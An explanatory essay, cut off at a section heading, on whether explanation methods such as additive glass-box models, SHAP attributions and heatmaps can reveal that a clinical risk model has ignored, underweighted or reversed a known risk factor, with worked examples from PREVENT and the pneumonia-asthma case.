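# Can explanations reveal that a medical AI model has ignored a known risk factor, and how to check them against clinical evidence

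## What it means for a medical model to ignore a known factor

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that they have a disease or will develop one within a set time. Doctors use these models to make decisions such as whether to offer a statin or how extensive an operation on an ovarian tumour should be. Many are regression equations with a few dozen terms at most. Newer ones include random forests (large collections of decision trees) and neural networks, and nobody can work out how these reach a prediction by reading through them. Either kind can be accurate on average and still mishandle a risk factor that medicine has understood for decades. An explanation method is a tool that describes what drove a model's predictions, and the question here is whether such a tool would reveal that kind of mistake.

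### One model in detail

PREVENT is a set of equations that the American Heart Association developed in 2023 to estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next 10 or 30 years. MDCalc, an online collection of medical calculators, gives the full formula. The inputs are age, cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes, smoking, and whether the person takes blood pressure drugs or statins. The formula multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds everything up to a total *x*, and turns that total into a probability:

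$$\text{risk} = \frac{e^{x}}{1+e^{x}}$$

The total *x* is the log-odds of the event, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so a yes-or-no factor with coefficient *b* multiplies the odds of disease by e^*b*, which is called the odds ratio.

For a 55-year-old woman with a systolic pressure of 130, ordinary cholesterol, healthy kidneys and no diabetes, who doesn't smoke and takes no medication, the PREVENT formula gives a 10-year risk of 3.5%. If she smokes, the formula adds 0.536 to her log-odds, an odds ratio of 1.71, and her risk rises to 5.9%. If she has diabetes instead, it adds 0.867, an odds ratio of 2.38, and her risk rises to 8.0%. The 2025 American guideline on hypertension treats a 10-year risk of 7.5% or more as a reason to lean towards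 medication. If she had diabetes, a version of PREVENT that ignored it would put her well below that threshold.

### Why good overall figures can hide the error

Researchers usually judge a model on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk, and it is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is whether the predicted risks match what happens. For example, if a model is well calibrated, 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*).

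A model can rank patients by risk well but estimate their probabilities badly. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, tested ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its AUC was 0.91, which means it ranked them very well, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but make the model useless for decisions about surgery.

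Doing well on both is still no guarantee about any single factor. The AUC is a blunt instrument for this purpose. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers*, simulated thousands of scenarios in which a model gains one new risk factor, and measured how much the AUC improved. The gain was larger when the factor was common and had a high odds ratio. It was smaller when the model was already accurate, and smaller again when the factor overlapped with an existing input. They then tried it on 8,635 patients admitted to hospital in Ontario with heart failure. Adding frailty to a model that used only age raised the AUC from 0.636 to 0.641. Adding it to an established ten-item risk score moved the AUC from 0.753 to 0.754. (Frailty here meant that a doctor had written the word "frail" in the notes, a crude measure, which may account for some of the tiny gain.)

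If adding a real factor barely raises the AUC, dropping one will barely lower it. Even strong factors do little to rank patients by risk on their own. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* gives the example of a yes-or-no marker that is present in 80% of people with a disease. With an odds ratio of 1.5, the marker alone achieves an AUC of 0.54, and it would need an odds ratio of 50 to reach 0.86.

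Calibration can also fail to show the error. Suppose that one in ten women like the 55-year-old above has diabetes, and that PREVENT correctly estimates their risk as 8.0% with diabetes and 3.5% without. A model with no diabetes term could predict the group average, 4.0%, for all of them. Since 4.0% of them would go on to have the event, the calibration plot would look perfect, even though the model's prediction for the women with diabetes would be half their true risk.

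To rule this out, predicted risks would have to be right for every possible combination of inputs. Statisticians call this strong calibration, and Van Calster and colleagues describe it in their 2019 paper as a "utopic goal". A practical substitute is to check calibration separately in patients with and without diabetes, but this works only if somebody suspected diabetes and recorded it.

### Four ways to ignore a factor

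"The model ignores diabetes" can mean several things, which require different checks. The table shows the same 55-year-old woman, now with diabetes, and only how PREVENT handles her diabetes changes.

| What happens to diabetes | Her predicted 10-year risk |
|---|---|
| Formula as published | 8.0% |
| Not among the inputs | 3.5% |
| An input, but with no effect | 3.5% |
| Effect too small (half the published coefficient) | 5.3% |
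| Effect reversed | 1.5% |

The first kind of failure, a factor missing from the inputs, is common. Often nobody collected the data or thought of the factor. Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* that earlier American heart risk models had no measure of kidney function. They varied one PREVENT input at a time and held the rest at average values. For a 50-year-old woman, going from excellent to very poor kidney function raised the predicted risk from 1.7% to 13.8%. The older models could not draw that distinction, except to the extent that another input acted as a proxy, meaning that it carried much of the same information.

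An explanation limited to a model's inputs cannot reveal this kind of gap, because it divides credit for a prediction only among those inputs. Kidney function was not one of them, so no such explanation will list it, even with a score of zero. To find the omission, someone has to check the inputs against a list of factors that should be there.

A factor can also be among a model's inputs and have little or no effect on its predictions. In *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) picked 58 predictors of falls from the medical literature and fitted a random forest to records of people over 50 in south-east Scotland. They scored how much each predictor contributed and found 22 of them negligible. A standard regression model without those 22 ranked patients practically as well as one with all 58, so it is far from obvious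 that ignoring them was a mistake.

An underweighted factor is the hardest to spot because it still shifts the predicted risk in the right direction. Diabetes raises the predicted risk for the woman in the table, but not enough to cross the 7.5% threshold. Reversed factors are the most alarming. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) describes one in a bladder cancer model that used data from 435 trial patients. A much-discussed pneumonia model also counted asthma as protective.

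### Kinds of explanation

Checking PREVENT for any of this is easy because anyone can look up its diabetes coefficient. A model whose learned effects can be read directly is called a glass-box model. Examples include regression equations, small decision trees, and models that add up one curve per input, so that a doctor can see where the curve for blood pressure bends. Other models require post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, accept post-hoc explanations if researchers also test their stability and validate them clinically, but want a glass-box model as the benchmark wherever it predicts about as well.

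The most common post-hoc explanation for tables of patient data is an attribution, a score for how much each input contributed to a prediction. Many attribution methods rest on the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among the players of a team. For a model with a set *N* of *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

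Here *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in the set *S*. The formula takes the change in the prediction when input *i* is added and averages it over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

Suppose the 55-year-old woman smokes and has diabetes, which gives her a risk of 13.0%, compared with 3.5% if she had neither. Adding diabetes first raises her risk from 3.5% to 8.0%, an increase of 4.5 points. Adding it after smoking raises her risk from 5.9% to 13.0%, an increase of 7.1 points. The Shapley value of diabetes is the average of these two increases, 5.8 points. The same method gives smoking 3.7 points, and the two values add up to the full 9.5-point difference. A real model also needs values for the inputs that haven't been added yet. These usually come from other patients, and the choice of values affects the scores.

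SHAP is the popular software version of this. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* (Li, 2026) shows a typical output, which ranks ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the heart pumps out at each beat) first, followed by diabetes, age, hypertension and a blood marker of kidney function. Li's best model was a logistic regression, a glass-box model, so its coefficients could be inspected without SHAP. A SHAP value describes the model, not the disease, and Zhang and colleagues stress that a high value is no evidence that the factor causes anything.

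The other families matter most for medical images, where the inputs are pixels and a score for each pixel means little by itself. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021) reviews nine types, and three come up most here.

A heatmap displays an attribution on the image by colouring the regions that supposedly influenced the prediction. It shows where those regions are, but not how the model interpreted them. A bright patch over a lung could reflect the tumour or the chest drain beside it.

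A counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that would flip the prediction, such as an edit to a knee X-ray that is just enough to make the model grade it as arthritic. If the edit adds bone spurs, that is reassuring, because they are a known sign of arthritis. However, the software that generates the edited image may produce something that no real knee looks like.

In concept probing, a researcher picks a finding that doctors use, such as bone spurs, and tests whether it can be recovered from the network's internal activity. Some versions also test how much the finding affects the output. The first test alone can't show that the network uses the finding, since a network may contain information that doesn't affect its output.

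### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model computes, or by its plausibility, which is how well it matches what a clinician expects to hear. The distinction comes from the computer scientists Jacovi and Goldberg, and *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) repeats their argument that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement.

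*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of an image classifier that separates sick patients from healthy ones by reading patient information in the background of the scan. A heatmap that highlights the background would score very low on plausibility, because the tumour is elsewhere, but it would correctly show what the classifier used.

If a model has ignored a known risk factor, a faithful explanation of it should look wrong to a doctor, so an explanation that looks right is cause for concern. A hospital that picks its explanation method by asking clinicians which output seems most sensible may be choosing the method that is worst at revealing faults. Written explanations carry the same risk. *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026) found that commercial language models often gave plausible but weakly faithful reasons for their answers to medical questions.

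### What counts as clinical evidence

A known factor is a risk factor, finding or sign of disease that has an established link to the outcome in clinical studies or guidelines. Checking whether a model has ignored one requires evidence to compare the model with. The main sources are guidelines, meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies), cohort studies (which follow a group of people over time) and validated risk scores such as PREVENT.

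Sources of clinical evidence are not equally strong. A cohort study can show that people with some factor do worse without showing that the factor is the cause. A meta-analysis inherits the flaws of the studies in it, and a guideline recommendation may rest on large trials or on a committee's opinion. Risk scores have an advantage for checking a model because they give the size of an effect after accounting for other factors. The PREVENT score was built with data on about 3.3 million adults and tested on about as many others, but all of them came from American cohorts, and European guidelines generally use a different score.

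A good source also doesn't always supply a single number to check against. In PREVENT's formula for women, the odds ratio for diabetes is about 4.1 at age 35, 2.4 at 55 and 1.4 at 75. The direction of an effect can also depend on the range. Above a systolic pressure of 110, predicted risk rises as blood pressure rises, but below 110 it rises as pressure falls. A reviewer who expected an odds ratio of 2.4 for diabetes at every age, and higher risk with every increase in blood pressure, would wrongly conclude that PREVENT itself had mishandled both factors.

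Researchers take three broad positions on whether explanations can reveal that a medical model has ignored a known risk factor. The first is that explanations, especially those from glass-box models, can reveal ignored and reversed factors, and have done so in models built from real patients' data. The second is that post-hoc explanations cannot be relied on to reveal them, because they can look sensible when the model is faulty. The third is that a model that differs from the literature is not necessarily faulty, since it can predict well without reproducing the effects that clinical studies report.

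## The case that explanations expose ignored and misread factors

The first position is that people can correct errors they can see, but they can't see them in accuracy figures. Caruana (2017), a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, asked an audience to imagine a team with data on a million patients, thousands of good clinical inputs, and a model that reaches an AUC of 0.95 on test data. He said the model would not be safe to use on real patients, because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit it. His answer drew on a project he had worked on in the 1990s.

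### Asthma and pneumonia

The project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Neural networks did best, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

The team also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the team showed this rule to its doctors, who regard asthma as a serious risk in pneumonia. The doctors decided that the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early and get to a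 hospital quickly, and the hospital may send them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used such a model to decide who could go home would be withholding the treatment that had lowered their risk.

The team never used the neural network on patients because they worried about what else it had learned, according to Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They could have corrected for asthma in several ways, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients. But pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get aggressive treatment, and the network might then treat pregnancy as protective. The team went ahead with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma effect, but anyone could fix it by changing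 one coefficient.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a newer glass-box model. The dataset had 46 inputs for 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died. The model again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two effects that the original project had missed. None of these effects could be detected from the AUCs, which were 0.857 for the new model, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so treating asthma as protective improves a model's accuracy on them.

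The treatment explanation is less certain than its fame suggests. The 2015 paper states it as fact, but by Caruana's own account, the doctors only thought it probable. For chest pain and lung disease, the paper presents it only as a suspicion to investigate.

### How to fit and read an additive model

The newer model was a generalized additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

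$$\text{log-odds of death} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Here β₀ is a baseline and each *f* is the curve for one input. Ordinary logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line.

The software builds the curves from small decision trees, each of which uses a single input. It might start with age and fit a tree that removes a little of the model's current error. It then fits a tree for the next input to the remaining error, and keeps cycling through the inputs until more trees stop improving predictions for patients held back from training. The sum of all the age trees is the age curve. A common version of this method is called an explainable boosting machine. Caruana and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the patients to show how much each curve depends on which patients were in the data. They also added terms for 10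 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs, because some factors change each other's effect.

Each curve's height is measured in log-odds, and the curve is centred so that its average contribution is zero. The age curve is at −0.27 for patients under 50 and reaches +0.35 at age 86. With a baseline risk of 10% and everything else average, the risk is 7.8% for a patient under 50 and 13.6% for one aged 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the log-odds, which raises a 10% risk to at least 23%.

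Some oddities in a curve come from how hospitals record data. No patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, so the curve didn't distinguish between those rates, and the model appeared to ignore a vital sign. The dataset coded both normal and missing heart rates as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero.

### Editing a curve

An expert can repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises risk. The curves are centred and added together, so removing one leaves the others unchanged. But Caruana warns that deleting the asthma column before training doesn't solve the problem. Other inputs correlated with asthma can absorb part of its effect, and nobody can then see which ones did.

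Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors edit a model's risk curves with a mouse. One doctor on the team used it on a model that predicted which children at a large hospital would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model used data from 26,564 children and had an AUC of 0.865. Its temperature curve had a peak in risk at 96°F, which the doctor replaced with a straight line because there is no physiological reason for 96°F to be worse than 95°F. Between 103°F and 104°F the risk dipped, possibly because doctors were waiting to see whether drugs brought the fever down. The doctor flattened this dip, fearing it would make feverish children look healthier than they were. Above 104°F, the doctor had the software replace a series of small dips with the closest curve that never falls.

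The tool recalculates the model's accuracy after every edit, including for subgroups such as girls. It also logs the reason for each change and can undo it. These safeguards catch careless edits, but accuracy isn't enough to judge whether an edit like the asthma repair is right. Raising the asthma curve would make predictions worse on the pneumonia data, because the asthmatic patients in it did survive more often. The reasons for the edit come from clinical knowledge and the model's purpose. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for care would want to keep the asthma effect.

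### Language models as readers

Comparing dozens of curves with medical knowledge takes a lot of expert time. *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, for this task. The researchers wrote out each curve of a pneumonia model as a list of intervals with the curve's height in each. They gave GPT-4 one curve at a time, because the whole model was too long for it to process at once, and asked it to point out anything abnormal and suggest explanations.

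| Input | What GPT-4 flagged | Causes it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine (a marker of poor kidney function) | Risk falls above a level of about 5 | Few patients, or more aggressive care |
| Heart rate | Risk falls between 170 and 200 beats a minute | Data quality, confounding or few patients |
| Sodium | Risk is lower than expected at very low levels | Aggressive treatment |
| Albumin (a blood protein) | Some values are negative, which is impossible | Data errors |

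Most of these are the kind of reversal that an audit should catch. In these examples GPT-4 gave only possible causes and advice to investigate, although Lengerich and colleagues say the method can also suggest repairs. GPT-4 also ranked it as surprising that risk fell as systolic blood pressure rose, which a doctor would largely expect because low blood pressure is a danger sign in pneumonia. Asthma is missing from the ranked list of surprises, even though this dataset made the asthma example famous.

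A language model may also repeat information from its training data instead of describing the curve. When Lengerich and colleagues asked the older GPT-3.5 for surprises without giving it any model to interpret, it invented five, including a lower death rate among smokers. GPT-4 replied that it had nothing to interpret.

Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, followed this up with tests that have known answers. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly from curves and found the largest jump in 27 of 31. It recognised 11 of 12 curves that only rise or only fall, but it also put 9 of 50 others in that group, most of which nearly qualified. The most relevant test used a model of who survived the Titanic. Bordt and colleagues swapped the effects of being male and female, and GPT-4 described the swapped version correctly and called it counterintuitive.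 However, this test covered only one reversal, in a well-known story. The clinical check was just as small, with one clinician rating the creatinine answer as accurate and potentially useful.

Liu and Yang (2026) point out in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* that nobody had tested whether such surprises hold in new patients. Their auditor, the much newer GPT-6 Astra, saw only the predictions of models trained on stroke patients. It found nearly all the faults they had planted, but only 11% of the 601 unexpected relationships it listed from the unaltered models held in later patients, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs. It also listed an average of 22.5 problems per audit for explainable boosting machines, against 1.5 for logistic regression. Most of the problems listed for the boosting machines were small steps, which these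 models have everywhere because their curves are made of steps. A low hit rate matters less for finding faults than for making discoveries, since a pattern in the model but not in new patients may well be worth removing. The long lists are a bigger problem because somebody has to sort through them.

### The defence of post-hoc explanation

Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) extends the case to models that nobody can read directly. Oh concedes that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model, but argues that it can be useful, just as simplified models are useful to scientists, if its users state its limits and test what it suggests. The explanation shows a pattern in the model's behaviour. Experts use what they know to turn the pattern into a hypothesis, test it on data, and use the result to choose and refine the next explanation.

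Oh's example is a 2024 study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on stained images of pancreas tissue. The standard account of the disease centres on beta cells, which make insulin. Attributions suggested that the best model relied more on other hormone-producing cells and on nerve tissue. They also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distance from islets to fat cells and found, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, that the islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells.

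This is good evidence that attributions can lead researchers to something real, but weaker evidence that they describe the model correctly, because the measured distances would still be valid even if the attributions were wrong about what the model used. The example also shows how hard it is to tell a model's error from a discovery. A reviewer with a list of known factors might have criticized the model for neglecting beta cells, whereas Oh treats the same observation as a challenge to the standard account.

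Critics say approximate explanations can't be trusted, and Oh replies that a glass-box model is itself only an approximation of the disease. That is fair if the aim is to learn about diabetes, but the two aren't equivalent for checking a model. A glass-box curve is exactly what its model computes, however badly the model fits the disease, while a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Oh acknowledges that the argument rests mainly on one case study and doesn't specify how close an approximation has to be.

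### From glass boxes to black boxes

In the pneumonia case, the team found the asthma error in the rule learner's output and didn't extract it from the neural network, so the case doesn't show that a post-hoc method would have caught it. They inferred that the network, which was more accurate and trained on the same patients, must have learned the error too. This inference is reasonable, but it covers only errors that the readable model also contains. The rule learner had no rule about chest pain or heart disease, though Caruana believes the network had learned to treat both as protective.

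Lengerich and colleagues suggest a more direct route, which is to plot SHAP values as one curve per input that a doctor or a language model could read. They warn that such curves only approximate the black box and may be unstable. The alternative is to deliberately train a glass-box model on the same data and treat its oddities as warnings about both models, as the 1990s team did by luck.

That plan depends on the glass-box model showing what is in the data, and Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that this varies with how the model is fitted. They compared several kinds of additive model on ten datasets. The best four had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their curves sometimes conflicted. One intensive care dataset included a measure of how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood. Doctors rarely order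 it for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had replaced missing values with the average, 332. The tree-based model showed a sudden drop in risk at exactly 332, which exposes the problem. A model built from smooth curves couldn't change that abruptly, so it was distorted from 300 to 600 and underestimated the risk of patients who really had those values.

Tree-based models have the opposite weakness of sometimes showing jumps where the true risk is smooth. In the same dataset, the tree-based curve for systolic blood pressure jumped near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors starting stronger treatment at those levels. But when they generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still showed a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. *Neural Additive Models* (2020), which builds its curves from small neural networks, reports jumps at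 the same three pressures in the real data. That makes the jumps more believable, but a doctor with only the tree-based curve couldn't have told whether they were real.

Sparse models, which rely on a few inputs, are the most worrying here. Chang and colleagues made one by having the software always pick the most useful input next instead of cycling through them all. On records of American defendants, its overall error in predicting reoffending was within 0.5% of the standard version's. However, its curve for race was almost flat, and its error for Asian defendants was about 6% higher. That figure is uncertain because there were only 31 Asian defendants, but a sparse medical model could similarly neglect an input that matters only in a rare disease.

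If a hospital uses the sparse model, the flat curve still correctly shows that the input has little direct effect on the model's predictions. But if the hospital uses a neural network and keeps the sparse model only to help explain the network, the flat curve is not evidence that the network also ignores the factor.

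## The case that explanations cannot be trusted to expose them

Sceptics think every post-hoc explanation has the same problem as the sparse stand-in, because each one is separate from the model it describes. They propose two main remedies, which Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* calls interpretability by design and reliabilism. Interpretability by design means using a glass-box model from the start. Reliabilism means trusting a model because it has done well in thorough tests, whether or not anyone can explain it.

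### Explanations that differ from the model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a leading advocate of readable models, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the model. So the explanation must differ from the model somewhere, and users don't know where.

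Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. If one in ten patients has diabetes, a simple model used to explain the black box could match its predictions for 90% of patients and still differ from it for every patient with diabetes.

A stand-in can also match a model's predictions while using different inputs. American courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, and that race could matter in the simple model because it is correlated with age and criminal history. The medical equivalent would be a model that ignores a diabetes diagnosis but uses prescriptions for diabetes drugs. A stand-in could reproduce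 its predictions with a rule about diabetes, and a reviewer would wrongly conclude that the model takes the diagnosis into account.

Still, "must be wrong" is too strong here, because it applies only to an explanation that tries to reproduce the whole model. A statement about a single input, such as "the predicted risk never changes with diabetes", can be exactly true of a model with a billion parameters. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes the objection more carefully, arguing that either the explanation is unfaithful or nobody knows whether it is faithful. That version is harder to answer, because a SHAP chart comes with no guarantee that it is faithful. Oh cites a proof that SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how some models behave.

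Rudin recommends readable models for high-stakes decisions, and says that complex models are often no more accurate when the inputs are meaningful, as clinical measurements are. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences did about as well on data from one Florida county. The pneumonia data fit this pattern too, since the additive model had a slightly higher AUC than the random forest. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

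A readable model also makes it easier to notice a factor missing from the inputs. COMPAS doesn't consider the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know about the omission, which they could see if the formula were public.

Developers can also constrain a model so that its predicted risk never falls as a given input rises. This constraint would have stopped the pneumonia model from treating asthma as protective. But it still allows the predicted risk to stay flat or rise too little, so a model can satisfy it while ignoring or underweighting a risk factor.

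Rudin is one of the sternest critics of post-hoc explanations, but accepts that they can catch some faults. Heatmaps, for example, can show which part of an image a classifier leaves out. Rudin also discusses a neural network that relied on the word "portable" in chest X-rays, which indicated the type of X-ray machine, and writes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this.

### From a heatmap to a clinical reason

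The best-known medical version of the sceptical case is a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, which called explainable AI a "false hope" for health care. They worry that a heatmap shows a region but leaves the doctor to supply the reason it matters, and that people tend to supply the reason they would have had themselves. *Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare* (2023) describes the problem as people assuming that the feature they find important is the one the model used.

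Suppose a model predicts heart failure from chest X-rays, and its heatmap covers the heart. An enlarged heart is a known sign of heart failure, so a cardiologist will probably assume the model is using the heart's size. If it is responding to a pacemaker wire instead, the cardiologist will have no reason to suspect that it ignores heart size. Rudin illustrates how little a heatmap reveals about a model's reasons with a picture of a dog, for which the heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks almost identical to the one for "transverse flute".

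This objection is weaker for tables of patient data. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point out that body mass index and glucose have clear meanings, unlike a pixel on its own. If an attribution method highlights glucose, the doctor knows what the highlighted feature is, although the score may not accurately reflect how the model used it.

Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on rigorous validation in many populations. Medicine already judges some drugs this way. Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly fifty authors that includes Ghassemi, give the example of paracetamol (acetaminophen), which people have used safely for decades although scientists don't fully understand how it works. The group wants expert panels to verify and certify what AI systems produce, instead of trying to explain it to users.

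Validation that only compares predictions with outcomes, though, is a poor way to find an ignored or reversed factor, as the frailty and asthma examples showed. The radiologist Oakden-Rayner acknowledges in the University of Birmingham's *AI in health* that there is a wealth of evidence that standard tests don't adequately predict how AI systems will behave in the real world.

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), which Oakden-Rayner and Ghassemi co-wrote, sets out a fuller proposal. The auditor studies the model's mistakes, checks how it performs in subgroups of patients, and tries to make it fail. Liu and colleagues also count a correct output as an error if the model clearly reached it by a flawed process. They mention that a skin cancer model might rely on the marks surgeons draw on the skin instead of the lesion. To apply this definition, an auditor needs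 evidence of how the model reached its output, which accuracy figures can't provide.

Much of the sceptical case is about uses of explanations other than checking whether a model ignores a risk factor. Cinà and colleagues report that the 2021 article accepts explanations as useful for understanding a model in general, but objects to using them to judge a prediction for one patient. Afroogh and colleagues likewise criticise explanations meant to win users' trust, but accept that developers find the same tools useful for debugging. An auditor who asks whether a model ignores diabetes is asking about the model in general and looking for faults, but can still misread a heatmap just as a doctor can.

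### Reliability and faithfulness

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even if these problems were solved, an accurate model with a faithful explanation would not show how a disease works. Oh defended post-hoc explanation in 2024, and the newer paper explains what that defence can't support.

They describe a chain of approximations:

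$$f \leftarrow h^* \leftarrow g^*$$

Here *f* is the real relationship between the inputs and the disease, *h*\* is the model that approximates it, and *g*\* is the explanation that approximates the model. Reliability compares the model's predictions with what happened to patients. Faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither check uses the structure of the disease, meaning its causes and mechanisms. A model can predict a disease well from patterns unrelated to its causes, and a more faithful explanation only describes those patterns more accurately.

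Their main example is a 2021 study by Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee, who trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-back images from the same sources. Heatmaps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body. To check whether the networks relied on these markers, the researchers swapped them between positive and negative images. This changed the networks' output far more than swapping random patches of the same size.

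The markers predicted the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals, where that was no longer true. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reports a similar drop in performance for networks trained on images from a single region, which should have been less prone to the problem.

The heatmaps in this case were faithful, but they highlighted a letter in the same way as a cloudy patch of lung. The colours didn't show that the patch was a sign of disease and the letter an accident of data collection. Researchers could tell only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

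Oh and Jin then imagine a misleading clue that works at every hospital. A possible example is how patients sit or lie for the X-ray, which was consistently linked to the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. If every sick patient takes one position and every healthy patient takes another, a model that relies on position will make the same predictions as one that relies on signs of disease in the lungs, and their test results will be identical. Data from another hospital will distinguish the models only if the link between position and diagnosis doesn't hold there.

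Testing the model on a sick patient in the position typical of healthy patients would show whether it relies on the disease or the position. Researchers would have to create that case by editing an image, or find a ward that positions all patients the same way. Either way, they would need to know something about the disease or the hospital beforehand.

This example is a bigger problem for validation than for explanation. The model that relies on the patient's position ignores the signs of disease, and no accuracy test on the available patients can reveal this. A faithful explanation would differ between the two models, and a radiologist would know which one to worry about. It is less clear whether a heatmap could show this difference in practice, since a patient's position affects the whole image.

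According to Oh and Jin, even if a model were right about every possible patient, a faithful explanation of it might not describe the disease. Two models can give the same output for every input but calculate it differently, and perhaps only one of the calculations resembles the disease. Both models would be perfectly reliable and could have perfectly faithful explanations, so a scientist who treated either explanation as an account of the disease would be right only by luck. This matters a great deal to a biologist but very little to someone checking for ignored factors, because if both models respond in the same way to every change in a patient's diabetes status, either both have ignored diabetes or neither has.

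### What the argument rules out

By Oh and Jin's argument, a description of a model does not establish a claim about a disease. If an attribution method highlights nerve tissue in the pancreas, as in Oh's earlier example, the link between nerve tissue and diabetes is at most a hypothesis to test.

The search for an ignored factor goes in the opposite direction. It starts with a claim about the disease, such as the finding from cohort studies that people with diabetes have more heart attacks. If a faithful explanation then shows that a model's predicted risk doesn't change with diabetes, the model has ignored a known factor. Only the finding about predicted risk depends on the explanation, and faithfulness covers it because it is a claim about the model. The clinical knowledge comes from outside the explanation, as Oh and Jin say it must.

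They make the same point about building clinical knowledge into a model from the start, for example with a constraint that asthma can't lower risk, because that knowledge still comes from outside the model. Switching to readable models doesn't remove the need for outside knowledge either. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, warn that the coefficients of a transparent regression model, like SHAP values, don't generally show causes, though they accept auditing as a legitimate reason to use explanations.

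The remaining objection is that an explanation may not be faithful to the model. If it isn't, an auditor may pass a model that has ignored diabetes or wrongly flag one that hasn't.

### Deciding what to test

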